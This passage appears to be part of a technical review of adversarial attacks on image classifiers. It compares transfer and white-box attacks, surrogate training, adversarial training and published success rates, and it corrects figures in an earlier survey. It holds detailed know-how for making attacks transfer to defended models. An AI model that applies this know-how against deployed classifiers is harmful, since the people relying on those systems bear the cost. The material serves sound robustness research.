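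LGV's average also depends heavily on which targets are included. Fenaux and Kerschbaum used its results on ResNet-152, VGG-19 and Inception v3, which let them compare LGV with BIA on the same architectures. With momentum and input diversity, LGV fooled these models 89.6%, 82.2% and 45.4% of the time, an average of 72.4%. Gubri and colleagues tested eight targets, and LGV's average across them was 81.6%. Leaving out the other five therefore lowered the average by about nine points, more than the claimed seven-point gap.

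The experiments also counted success differently. Gubri and colleagues used only pictures that all eight targets had classified correctly, while Zhang and colleagues used the whole test set. Luo and colleagues must have excluded at least some existing errors, because a VGG-16 misclassifies about 30% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, and they reported that their attack succeeded on only 19%. This affects the relative score too. To calculate it for LGV, Fenaux and Kerschbaum subtracted the square of an ordinary error rate of about 24%, taken from other papers, but the targets made no errors on LGV's unaltered pictures.

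BIA's 93.48% also depends on taking the better of its two modules for each target. On the same five targets, the domain module alone averages 91.0% and the normalisation module alone averages 91.2%.

Two of the white-box figures for ImageNet are wrong. The summary table gives 95.56% for SSAH, but the survey's detailed table gives 98.56%, which matches the original paper. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also list LGV a second time, as a white-box attack with 97.1% success, but that figure is LGV's transfer result, with momentum, against a separately trained ResNet-50.

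With both corrections, the white-box averages range from 97.8% to 100%. LGV's 97.1%, now counted as a transfer result, is the survey's highest transfer figure on ImageNet, and LGV reached it with less than half of BIA's budget. The figure covers a single target whose architecture the attacker knew, but it is still some of the best evidence for the survey's own conclusion, and the survey had misclassified it as white-box.

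### A closer comparison inside one paper

Zhang and colleagues' results allow a better comparison than the survey's. They attacked VGG-16 and DenseNet-169 with every method, using each network both as the surrogate for the other and as a white-box target. They used the same images, perturbation budget (10/255) and method of counting errors throughout. The table shows the errors caused by the strongest attack of each type, counted over the whole ImageNet test set.

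| Target | White-box success | Transfer success | Surrogate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.60% | 96.83% | DenseNet-169 | 2.8 points |
| DenseNet-169 | 99.37% | 77.28% | VGG-16 | 22.1 points |

In the survey's terms, the two transfer attackers knew the same two things, the training data and a list of architectures that included the right one. But one lost about 3 points and the other about 22. If we count only pictures that the targets originally classified correctly, the gaps are about 4 and 29 points, assuming the attacks corrected none of the targets' mistakes.

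The larger gap would presumably shrink if the attacker used several surrogates or a method like LGV, since all of these attacks used only one trained network. The best white-box results also came from CDA, an older generator method, rather than BIA, which was designed for transfer. Even so, the comparison shows that a single average such as seven points can't describe every attacker with the same information.

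### The result on defended models

Fenaux and Kerschbaum also report that Adversarial Example Games did well against defended CIFAR-10 models. In their summary, its average success rate is 47.52%, compared with 42.13% for A3 and 41.70% for ACG, the two white-box attacks. Taken literally, this would mean that an attacker does better without the target's weights.

Part of the explanation is an arithmetic error. The five results in the average are 52.2%, 49.9%, 41.4%, 47.5% and 21.6%, and their mean is 42.52%. But the corrected average would still put the transfer attack slightly ahead of both white-box attacks.

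The rest of the explanation is that the attacks had different targets. The white-box figures are averages over twelve RobustBench models, all trained with strong forms of adversarial training. Four of the five transfer targets had instead gone through Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial images made against other, fixed models to the training data. The survey has no white-box results for these four models and no transfer results for the twelve RobustBench models.

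The relative scores make the two attacks look even closer, at 0.167 for the transfer attack and 0.163 for A3. This is partly because averaging squares gives uneven results a higher score. The transfer attack's success ranged from 21.6% to 52.2%, while A3's stayed between 34% and 47%. Averaging the error rates before squaring them reverses the order, with 0.156 for the transfer attack and 0.162 for A3. A3 also added more error, at 29.6 points compared with 26.8, though the models still differ.

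The fifth transfer target is the most informative because it is a public model that Madry and colleagues trained on pictures attacked with PGD. Adversarial Example Games raised its error from 12.9% to only 21.6%, and the four older transfer attacks that Bose and colleagues tested raised it to between 16.0% and 17.2%. The model by Madry and colleagues on RobustBench has almost exactly the same error on unattacked pictures, so it is very probably the same network. AutoAttack raises its error to 55.96% at nearly the same budget. If the two are the same network, the gap on this model is about 34 points, nearly five times the claimed seven.

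Bose and colleagues got the 21.6% by attacking an adversarially trained model with non-robust source models, which they state made their task harder than the public challenge the target came from. An attacker who knew the most important fact about the target's training, that it was adversarial, would train the source models the same way. The 21.6% therefore doesn't show how well an attacker could do with the defender's training function.

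The figures for the other defended models are also less certain than those for undefended ones. Bose and colleagues trained ten undefended models of each architecture, but their computing budget allowed only one ensemble-trained model of each, so they couldn't measure how much the ensemble-trained models' results would change with another seed.

The survey has no transfer results for defended ImageNet models. ACG, with full access to the weights, had an average success rate of 68.5% on five such models, which already misclassified 39.3% of the unaltered images. Fenaux and Kerschbaum say they cannot tell whether the strong transfer results on undefended ImageNet models extend to defended ones.

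### What a matched comparison would hold fixed

Fenaux and Kerschbaum acknowledge many of the problems with their comparison. They call their ImageNet comparison of transfer attacks "disparate" and admit that they eventually ran out of fair comparisons to make. They treat BIA's CIFAR-10 result as unreliable because its target was a custom model, but still use it as their main example of how much an attacker loses without the right data. They also complain that only two of the papers in their evaluation used a standard framework, RobustBench, and that too few papers test defended models.

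Most of the transfer attacks in the survey rely on surrogates, and training a surrogate means choosing an architecture, data, a loss, an optimiser and many other settings. The survey's most useful observation is that papers rarely mention it as an assumption when these choices match the target's, although a match helps the attacker a great deal. A reader then can't tell whether a high success rate was achieved by an attacker who knows only the task or by one who has the defender's code. This partly explains the mistakes in the survey's table, because its compilers had to infer what the attacker knew from each paper's experiments.

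Madry and colleagues had already used a better design, testing several attackers on the same adversarially trained network. Besides white-box attackers, they included one who uses an independently trained copy of the network, one who uses a copy trained only on ordinary pictures, and one who uses a different architecture. Comparing these attackers shows how much each missing piece of knowledge weakens the attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey describes these attackers only to show how its notation records what an attacker knows, and leaves the results out of its comparison.

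To measure the gap properly, researchers would attack the same targets with both methods, using the same pictures, norm, budget and rule for counting success. Both attacks would use the full budget. The white-box attack would also have to be strong against the particular target, which matters little on undefended models but a great deal on defended ones. For example, SSAH reached almost 100% on an undefended CIFAR-10 model, but on a model defended with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, it raised the error from 15.08% to only 21.32%. A3 raised the error of what appears to be the same model to 46.99%. A study that used SSAH as its white-box attack on this model could have reported almost no gap, even if its transfer attack was poor.

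For the transfer attack, the researchers would have to choose the surrogates, method and settings before seeing any results on the target. They could tune these choices on other models from the same training function, as a real attacker could. They would then start with retrained copies of the target as surrogates and remove one piece of the attacker's knowledge at a time, for example by changing only the architecture or only the data, while keeping the number of surrogates and the amount of computation the same.

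They would also need several targets that differ only in their seeds. In Bose and colleagues' experiments, the error rates on Wide ResNets had a margin of two to three points either way, even after averaging. A seven-point difference is large enough to detect despite that variation, but the difference of about three points that their same-architecture results suggest would be hard to distinguish from noise with only one or two targets.

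## Adversarially trained targets

White-box attacks succeed against adversarially trained classifiers by a small margin, if at all, so the linear example suggests that the gap between transferable and white-box attacks should be wider on these classifiers than on undefended ones. Knowing how the target was trained should also matter more here, because the training is the entire defence.

### Training as a min-max problem

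Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here δ is the change to the picture, and E is the average over pictures and their labels. The inner maximum is the white-box attacker's problem. The outer minimum is the developer's problem, which is to find weights that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted change. Training repeats two operations on each batch of pictures:

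1. Attack the batch with PGD, using the network's current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 from a random start, within a budget of 8/255.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, which keep their original labels.

The weight update treats the attacked pictures as fixed, although the worst change to a picture would shift as the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and has a single worst change, because a small step that lowers the loss at that change also lowers the maximum loss. Real networks aren't perfectly smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum, but in the experiments the loss on attacked pictures fell consistently during training.

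In adversarial training, the defender commits first and the attacker sees the weights, whereas in Bose and colleagues' game the attacker commits to a generator before the classifier responds. A low inner maximum (the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause) limits transfer attacks too, because it covers changes found using any model. But the training does not control how far a transferred change falls short of that maximum, and this shortfall determines the gap between transfer and white-box attacks.

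Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on details that an attacker can overwrite within the budget, so a perturbation that fools ordinary networks by overwriting those details has little effect on an adversarially trained one. The remaining weaknesses may also depend more on the seed. Mądry and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers that differed only in their initial weights, and compared their gradients on the same pictures. The gradients were somewhat correlated in ordinary pairs, and much less so in pairs trained on adversarial pictures made by a one-step attack. In the linear example, a weaker correlation means more seed noise relative to the common part m, so even an attacker with unlimited copies can recover only a smaller share of the white-box gain.

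They also ran PGD on individual images from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at peaks with almost the same loss, but the peaks were far apart, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. An attacker with one surrogate can therefore find many perturbations that work about equally well on it, but cannot tell from the surrogate alone which ones would also work on the target.

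### One target, several surrogates

The paper's main CIFAR-10 target is an adversarially trained ResNet with layers ten times wider than usual. The table shows its accuracy on the full test set under seven-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, for each network the attacker used to compute the attacks.

| Network used for the attack | Target's accuracy | Success, all pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
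| None (unaltered pictures) | 87.3% | 12.7% | – |
| The target itself (white-box) | 50.0% | 50.0% | – |
| Retrained copy | 64.2% | 35.8% | 14.2 points |
| Narrower ResNet, also adversarially trained | 72.1% | 27.9% | 22.1 points |
| Copy trained only on ordinary pictures | 86.0% | 14.0% | 36.0 points |

An attacker who lacked only the seed lost 14.2 points relative to a white-box attacker, about twice the gap that Fenaux and Kerschbaum claimed for undefended models. An attacker who had the right architecture and data but didn't know about the adversarial training lost another 21.8 points, which made the attack almost useless. Knowing how the defender trained the network closed about 60% of the gap between that attacker and a white-box one.

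Seven steps of PGD on the retrained copy also did much better than Adversarial Example Games, which used a more elaborate method, a trained generator, but no adversarially trained surrogates. It raised the error of a nearly identical network to only 21.6%.

The narrower network only partly tests the effect of a different architecture, since its design is otherwise the same. Mądry and colleagues tried a more distinct architecture only on MNIST, where the target kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack, 95.7% under the strongest attack from a retrained copy, and 95.4% under the strongest attack from the other architecture. Not knowing the architecture did not make the transfer attack less effective there, but both transfer attacks were weak.

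The true gap could be larger or smaller than 14.2 points. Running the white-box attack for 20 steps instead of seven cut the CIFAR-10 target's accuracy to 45.8%, which widens the gap, and AutoAttack would probably widen it slightly more. The transfer attacker used only one copy of the target, and averaging over several copies would presumably narrow the gap.

The loss function mattered far more for transfer than for the white-box attack. With a Carlini-Wagner loss, the white-box attack reduced accuracy to 46.8%, about the same as PGD, but the attack from the retrained copy reduced it to only 78.7%. This is probably because the loss, in its basic form, stops changing once the surrogate misclassifies the image, so the altered image stays close to the surrogate's decision boundary, as in Katzir and Elovici's experiments.

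The paper's appendix repeats the test on two other targets with the same wide architecture and data, one of which is undefended. Attacks transferred from a retrained copy reduced the undefended target's accuracy to 0.0%, while the seven-step white-box attack reduced it to only 4.1%, so the white-box attack was too weak and the true gap is zero.

The other target was trained on images from a one-step attack. This form of adversarial training takes less computation, but it gave the target no resistance to PGD. The white-box attack and the attack from a retrained copy both reduced accuracy to 0.0%, while an attack from an ordinary copy left it at 56.5% and one from a PGD-trained copy left it at 71.6%. Anyone who tested only with those last two surrogates would have thought the network fairly robust. An attack from a narrower network trained by the same one-step method still left 51.7% accuracy,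 so in this case the attacker needed both the training method and the architecture.

Attacks made on a retrained copy therefore did as well as white-box attacks on the two networks that PGD defeats completely. Not knowing the seed weakened the attack only on the network that adversarial training had made resistant to PGD, where the gap was 14.2 points.

### Surrogates trained by the defender's method

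In *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the attacker copies the defender's training method. Their defence adds the same pattern, called a trigger, to every picture before classifying it. The trigger is either random and fixed or learned along with the network's weights. They train the network to classify pictures correctly with the trigger and to guess at random without it, which makes the loss rise very quickly in the direction that removes the trigger. An ordinary surrogate has no such direction, so perturbations computed on it tend not to point that way.

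The surrogates and targets used the same architectures, five on the CIFAR datasets and six on ImageNet, and the attacks had a budget of 8/255. The table compares ordinary surrogates with surrogates trained by the target's own method. Each figure is the targets' average accuracy under the same four attacks: PGD, a close variant of it, momentum and input diversity.

| Dataset and defence | Unaltered pictures | Ordinary surrogates | Same-method surrogates | Loss from disclosure of the method |
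|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.3% | 82.1% | 67.3% | 14.8 points |
| CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | 93.1% | 72.2% | 65.1% | 7.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, learned trigger | 91.9% | 83.7% | 62.0% | 21.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 55.5% | 54.1% | 40.9% | 13.2 points |
| ImageNet (100 classes), adversarial training | 57.3% | 56.2% | 46.0% | 10.2 points |

Attacks from ordinary surrogates barely affected the adversarially trained targets on any of the three datasets. Surrogates trained the same way as the target did far more damage, and PGD alone cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 61.9%. The learned trigger looked slightly better than adversarial training when the attacker used ordinary surrogates, but it was five points worse when the attacker copied the method. Much of its apparent strength came from testing it with surrogates that lacked a trigger.

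The same-method test seems to have left out pairs in which a network attacks itself. Undefended CIFAR-10 models faced ordinary surrogates in both tests, yet their average accuracy was 17.0% in the same-method test and 13.7% in the other. This is almost exactly the difference to expect if only the other test included each network attacking itself, with an accuracy near zero. If so, the same-method surrogates never shared the target's architecture, and an attacker who also knew the architecture might have done better.

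Yu and colleagues don't report these targets' accuracy under white-box attack, so their results show how much the method helps an attacker but not how far it still falls short of a white-box attack.

### White-box and transfer attacks on the same models

Li and colleagues report both white-box and transfer results for their CIFAR-10 models. They study robust distillation, which trains a small network, the student, to match the predictions of a larger adversarially trained one, the teacher. The aim is to make the student more robust than adversarial training alone would. They compared their method, CGARD, with eight others, using a ResNet-18 as the target each time. They attacked each target directly and with adversarial examples generated on three robust surrogates: a WideResNet, a VGG-19 and a MobileNet-V2.

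The MobileNet-V2 with a Carlini-Wagner loss gave the strongest transfer attack against all nine targets. The table compares it with a white-box attack using the same loss and with AutoAttack. All attacks had a budget of 8/255, and accuracy is measured on all test images.

| Training method of the target | White-box, same loss | AutoAttack | Transfer | Gap, same loss | Gap, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
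| PGD adversarial training | 50.57% | 48.04% | 62.41% | 11.8 points | 14.4 points |
| TRADES | 49.37% | 47.63% | 62.26% | 12.9 points | 14.6 points |
| AdaAD (distillation) | 53.36% | 52.02% | 65.42% | 12.1 points | 13.4 points |
| CGARD (distillation) | 53.69% | 52.46% | 65.52% | 11.8 points | 13.1 points |

The gap between transfer attacks and AutoAttack ranged from 13.1 to 15.5 points across all nine targets. Distillation made the targets harder to fool with both transfer and white-box attacks, but left the gap nearly unchanged.

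The attacker in these tests knew less than one who has the training function. None of the surrogates was a ResNet-18, and Li and colleagues call them robust without saying how they trained them, so the surrogates may not have been trained with the target's method. The attacker also used only one surrogate at a time. The gap of 13 to 15 points is therefore probably larger than a well-informed attacker would face, but we can't tell from the study by how much. The WideResNet, by far the largest of the three surrogates, was the weakest for every target, though the choice of surrogate made only a small difference. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues' narrower network kept 65.2% accuracy against attacks from the wide version, compared with 57.7% against attacks from a retrained copy of itself.

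*CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, adds a robust ResNet-18 to the surrogates, which brings the test closer to using a retrained copy of the target. But the transfer tests run PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack for 100 steps, while the white-box tests run them for only 20, so subtracting one result from the other would understate the gap. AutoAttack is the better white-box reference for the ResNet-18 targets, which classified 48.0% to 53.1% of images correctly under it.

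Results for ordinary PGD adversarial training are similar across laboratories and years. With one robust surrogate and a budget of 8/255, the strongest transfer attack left the target with 64.2% accuracy in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiment, 61.9% in Yu and colleagues' and 62.4% in Li and colleagues'. The architectures differed, and only the 2017 surrogate was a true retrained copy of the target. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from adversarially training the surrogate, although the narrower network's weaker result in 2017 shows that architecture can still matter.

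### Do robust models share a weakness?

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) make the stronger claim that adversarial training gives different networks the same weakness, so its widespread use could make transfer attacks more dangerous for everyone.

They trained 36 ImageNet architectures adversarially and took ordinarily trained versions of them from a public library. Their training method, free adversarial training, saves computation by using each batch several times and updating the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient calculation. The transfer test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, with an ordinary and a robust version of each. The attack combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 versions of each picture, from nearly black to full brightness. They ran it on 2,000 pictures with a perturbation budget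 of 16/255.

The paper reports the targets' average accuracy under attack. The other columns follow from its figures for unaltered pictures.

| Surrogates | Targets | Unaltered | Under attack | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66% |
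| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 | 80% |

The most striking result is the robust targets' 13.16% accuracy after the attack, compared with 26.58% for the other targets. Awad and colleagues take this contrast as a sign of a weakness that robust models share. But the robust targets were already 14 points less accurate before the attack, and attacks from robust surrogates lowered accuracy by about 51 points in both groups, so nearly all of the contrast was there from the start. As a share of original accuracy, however, the robust targets lost more, so the evidence for a special weakness depends on which measure is used.

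The comparison between surrogates is more convincing because it uses the same targets. Replacing ordinary surrogates with robust ones increased the damage to robust targets from 16 points to 51, but the damage to ordinary targets only from 45 to 52. Attacks built on robust surrogates clearly exploit weaknesses in robust targets that attacks built on ordinary surrogates do not, but adversarial training need not have created those weaknesses. Another explanation is that all these networks share some weaknesses, and ordinary networks have additional ones that adversarial training removes. An attack on an ordinary surrogate would rely largely on the additional weaknesses and fail on a robust target, while an attack on a robust surrogate could use only the shared ones and would work on both. The nearly equal losses of 51 and 52 points fit this explanation at least as well.

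The budget is a more serious problem, because the robust models were trained against changes of up to 2/255 and the transfer attack could make changes of up to 16/255. White-box PGD cut the eight robust targets' average accuracy to 36% at 2/255 and 10% at 5/255, so they had very little resistance left at 16/255. A perfect white-box attack could have beaten transfer from the robust surrogates by at most 13.2 points on these targets, but this is weak evidence about the gap at a budget the defence was meant to handle. To test for a shared weakness at that budget, the researchers would have to repeat the transfer attacks at 2/255 and compare them with white-box attacks on the same pictures.

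The results for individual pairs are also evidence against a single weakness common to all robust models. The average accuracy of robust convolutional targets fell to 9.0% when the surrogate was also a robust convolutional network, but only to about 24% when it was a robust vision transformer, which has a very different design. As evidence for why perturbations transfer, Awad and colleagues map the areas of an image that influence each network's answer. The robust DenseNet-121 relied more on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. These differences may help explain the transfer, but the study doesn't test whether changing those areas is what fools the targets.

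Ordinary surrogates sometimes worked better than robust ones against undefended targets. Attacks made with an ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while those made with a robust DenseNet-121 cut it to 12.0%. Ordinary surrogates also did better when attacks were transferred from the smaller to the larger EfficientNet and from the smaller to the larger vision transformer. An attacker who knows the target's architecture and that it is undefended may therefore do best with an ordinary surrogate from the same family, though robust surrogates helped more when the attacker lacked this information.

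### The Scissors Effect

How strongly the attacker trains a robust surrogate also matters. Jiang and Chen attacked an undefended Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, using an ordinary ResNet-50 and others adversarially trained with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They gave the attacks a budget of 16/255 and ran each with momentum alone and then with input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image.

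| Surrogate's training budget | Success with momentum | With input diversity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 points |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 points |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 points |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 points |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 points |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 points |

Success rates are calculated over all 500 pictures. A little adversarial training more than doubled the surrogate's success rate, but most of that gain was lost when the surrogate was trained at 8/255. This may help explain why Awad and colleagues' surrogates, trained at 2/255, worked well on undefended models, while those of Mądry and colleagues, trained at 8/255, did not. Attacks made on the latter's robust wide network cut the accuracy of an undefended one only from 95.2% to 79.7%. The two studies also used different datasets and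 attack budgets, so training strength may be only part of the reason.

Input diversity strengthened attacks from the ordinary surrogate and weakened those from every robust one. Jiang and Chen call this the Scissors Effect because the two success curves diverge as the attack transforms the picture more often. They suggest that it depends on how noisy the surrogate's gradient is. Changing each colour value by at most 1/255 noticeably alters the gradient's direction in an ordinary ResNet-50, with an average cosine of about 0.64 between the gradients before and after. In a robust ResNet-50 the cosine is about 0.98. Averaging gradients over resized pictures cancels noise, which helps attacks from the ordinary network. The robust network's gradient has little noise to cancel, so resizing mostly distorts it.

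Jiang and Chen checked this by measuring both effects. Resizing and padding shifted the gradient by a similar amount in ordinary and robust networks, but averaging made its direction less variable in all six ordinary networks and more variable in eight of the nine robust ones. The exception was the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255. Its gradient was as noisy as an ordinary network's, so input diversity should have helped it, yet its success rate fell by 6.6 points. The explanation is therefore incomplete. In a separate experiment, resizing caused most of the harm, lowering robust surrogates' success rates by 9.7 points on average, compared with 2.3 for shifting the picture.

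Most of these tests used undefended targets, and the effect almost disappears on robust ones. On CIFAR-10, input diversity made attacks from one robust surrogate 6.8 points weaker against an undefended VGG-16 but 0.1 points stronger against an adversarially trained target. Yu and colleagues also found little difference in their same-method test, where adversarially trained targets kept 69.3% accuracy under momentum and 69.1% under input diversity. On ImageNet, input diversity made attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 about one point stronger against robust ResNet-50s, compared with 13 points against the undefended Swin-B. The setting can badly distort a measured gap on undefended models, but it probably doesn't account for the gap of about 14 points on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models.

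## Which piece of knowledge matters most

An attacker who has the defender's training function and data knows the target's training images, architecture, and training method. To measure how much each helps the attack, researchers have to remove one and hold the other two fixed. Few experiments do this cleanly, and the results for training data look contradictory at first.

### Training data

*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker the target's architecture but varies how many training pictures and classes the surrogate shares with the target. In one of its examples, a hospital has a private model that judges pain from patients' faces. Someone trying to obtain drugs could collect similar pictures but wouldn't know the hospital's exact data or pain categories.

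Each network learned half of a dataset's classes from half of its images, so the training sets stayed the same size while the overlap ranged from none to complete. The attack was PGD with 1,000 steps and a budget of 0.3. That is about 77/255, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Success was the drop in the target's accuracy on the classes both networks had learned, so it counts only the errors the attack added. The table shows how success correlated with each kind of overlap.

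| Dataset | Correlation with shared pictures | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, the attack fairly consistently did better when the surrogate and the target shared more pictures. On CIFAR-10, it did better when they shared no pictures than when they shared all of them, which the researchers could not explain. On the larger datasets, results varied widely between runs when the networks had few classes in common. A correlation measures how steadily success rises with overlap, but not how many points it rises.

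One problem is that an attack can fool the surrogate by pushing a picture towards a similar class, such as another breed of dog, that the target may not have. At each step of their attack, Richards and colleagues hid 100 random selections of the surrogate's classes in turn and averaged the resulting changes. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the number of shared classes hardly affected the success of this masked attack, but success fell as the networks shared fewer training pictures. An attacker can run the same test on two networks of their own that share no training pictures and few classes, and treat the result as a rough lower bound on success against the target.

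*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) used far fewer pictures, training each surrogate on at most 20 from two classes. That is too few to train a useful classifier, so the surrogate was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. The best version learned to turn every picture in a class into the same example picture of that class. The attack alters a picture until its reconstruction moves away from its own class's example and towards the other one, then enlarges the resulting change in the autoencoder's internal features.

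With budgets of 0.08 and 0.1 (about 20/255 and 26/255), the autoencoder attack sometimes fooled ImageNet classifiers as often as an attack using a ResNet-50 trained on the full training set. It also cut the accuracy of a commercial celebrity recogniser from 100% to 15.40%, using only ten face pictures for each adversarial example. But on ImageNet, the ResNet-50 attack took 300 ordinary gradient steps, while the autoencoder attack replaced the last 100 with steps that amplified the perturbation's effect inside the model, which may account for some of its success.

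Sun, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), make it possible to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the attack. They trained one ResNet-18 surrogate on all of ImageNet's training pictures and another on only 1,000 pictures from its validation set. They tried ordinary attacks on the surrogate's final output, and also attacks on its early layers, which alter a picture until its early features resemble those of a picture from another class. They also tried adding Error TransFormer (ETF) to the early-layer attack. ETF repeatedly looks for the small disturbances that would hinder the attack most and makes the attack work despite them, to allow for errors in early layers trained on so few pictures. The table gives the average accuracy of seven ImageNet targets, measured over all pictures.

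| Surrogate's data | Part attacked | PGD | With input diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 66.99% | 66.99% |
| 1,000 pictures | Final output | 50.31% | 44.15% |
| 1,000 pictures | Early layers | 26.69% | 25.67% |
| 1,000 pictures | Early layers with ETF | 17.37% | 17.68% |
| Full training set | Final output | 14.25% | 9.74% |

Sun and colleagues report that the attacker with 1,000 pictures came within about three points of the attacker with the full training set (17.37% versus 14.25%), but the two used different attacks. When both ran PGD on the final output, the attacker with 1,000 pictures did 36 points worse. Switching to early layers with ETF made up 33 of those points. If each attacker uses their best attack in the table, the difference is 7.6 points. It could be larger, because the comparison doesn't include an early-layer attack on the fully trained surrogate.

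The gap also depended on the target. With input diversity, the attacker with 1,000 pictures did only 2.5 points worse on Inception v3 but 15.5 points worse on ResNet-152, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. Full training data may therefore help most when the attacker also has roughly the right architecture.

The studies disagree mainly because they changed different things. Richards and colleagues kept the attack and the number of images fixed and changed which images the surrogate learned from. The few-image studies cut the number of images and designed a new attack to compensate. The early-layer attack targets features that many classifiers share, as BIA does by attacking middle layers. A network can learn the simplest of these features from few images.

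Not having the training set therefore weakens a standard attack a lot, but adapting the attack greatly reduces that loss. Richards and colleagues and Li, Guo and Chen used large budgets, which make it easier for a crude alteration to work, so their results may be too optimistic for an attacker limited to 4/255 or 8/255. Having pictures similar to the training set still helps. Bose and colleagues' generator, trained on other CIFAR-10 pictures, reached 87.0%, while BIA, which had only ImageNet pictures, averaged 47.19% on CIFAR-10.

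### Architecture

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained surrogates of five architectures on ImageNet and attacked targets of the same five, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). Their results for fully trained surrogates give a fairly direct measure of how much it helps to know the target's architecture. Target accuracy under attack averaged 8.2% when the surrogate had the same architecture and 20.8% when it had a different one. The difference averaged about 12.5 points and was between 11 and 15 points for each of the five targets. Four of the targets came from a public library, so their training settings may have differed from the surrogates'.

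A surrogate with an architecture closely related to the target's can work as well as one with the same architecture. SENet-18 is a ResNet-18 with an added component, and a ResNet-18 surrogate left the SENet-18 target with 5.49% accuracy, compared with 5.63% for a SENet-18 surrogate. At the other extreme, a MobileNetV2 surrogate left the DenseNet-121 target with 29.59% accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues tested broader differences, sorting ImageNet classifiers into four types by architecture (convolutional or transformer-like) and training (ordinary or adversarial). Their attack, DRAP, starts with five public models that cover all four types. As in LGV, the attacker trains each model further at a fairly high constant learning rate and saves the weights along the way. Saving them after each of 40 epochs gives 200 surrogates. At each step, DRAP takes one surrogate, finds a tiny extra change to the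 picture that would spoil the attack on it, then alters the picture so that the attack would still work after that change. This favours pictures in wide regions of high loss.

The researchers attacked 31 targets with 1,000 images and a budget of 4/255, then repeated the attack after removing all surrogates of one type. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against targets of that type.

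| Surrogates removed | All surrogates | After removal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 80.3% | 47.8% | 32.5 points |
| Ordinary transformer-like | 42.6% | 35.2% | 7.4 points |
| Adversarially trained convolutional | 24.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 points |
| Adversarially trained transformer-like | 20.2% | 16.6% | 3.6 points |

These rates seem to include pictures that the targets would have misclassified without an attack. Even a basic attack succeeded on 39.7% of pictures against a robust ResNet-50, whose rate was unusually high under every method. If the rates do include such pictures, the small losses in the last two rows are a larger share of the errors that the attack added.

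The choice of network within a type mattered less. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with a VGG-19, an Inception v3 or a DenseNet-121, success against ordinary convolutional targets fell by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and success against the other types changed by less than two points. However, they kept the other four surrogates, which could have made up for a poor replacement. One of these was ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. In a separate test, it did about as well alone as a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer together.

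Having some surrogates of each type mattered more than having many. Halving the number of surrogates of one type had little effect on success, and keeping a quarter of them was still much better than having none.

### Training method

Zheng and colleagues advise an attacker limited to a few surrogates to mix ordinary and adversarially trained networks before mixing architectures. Among networks with the same kind of training, they found that removing one architecture family from the surrogates usually lowered success against the other family too, so the two must share some weaknesses. Removing surrogates with one kind of training, by contrast, had little effect on success against targets with the other kind.

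The removal experiment alone doesn't strongly support this advice. Its largest loss, 32.5 points, came from removing an architecture family, and some adversarially trained surrogates always remained. The paper's appendix has a better test, in which the attacker has only two kinds of surrogate, an ordinary ResNet-50 and either an adversarially trained ResNet-50 or an ordinary vision transformer (ViT-B). The table shows DRAP's success after 50 steps with a budget of 16/255.

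| Targets | Second surrogate: robust ResNet-50 | Second surrogate: ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 97.3% | 94.9% |
| Ordinary transformer-like | 75.5% | 70.1% |
| Adversarially trained convolutional | 66.7% | 27.7% |
| Adversarially trained transformer-like | 54.8% | 18.9% |

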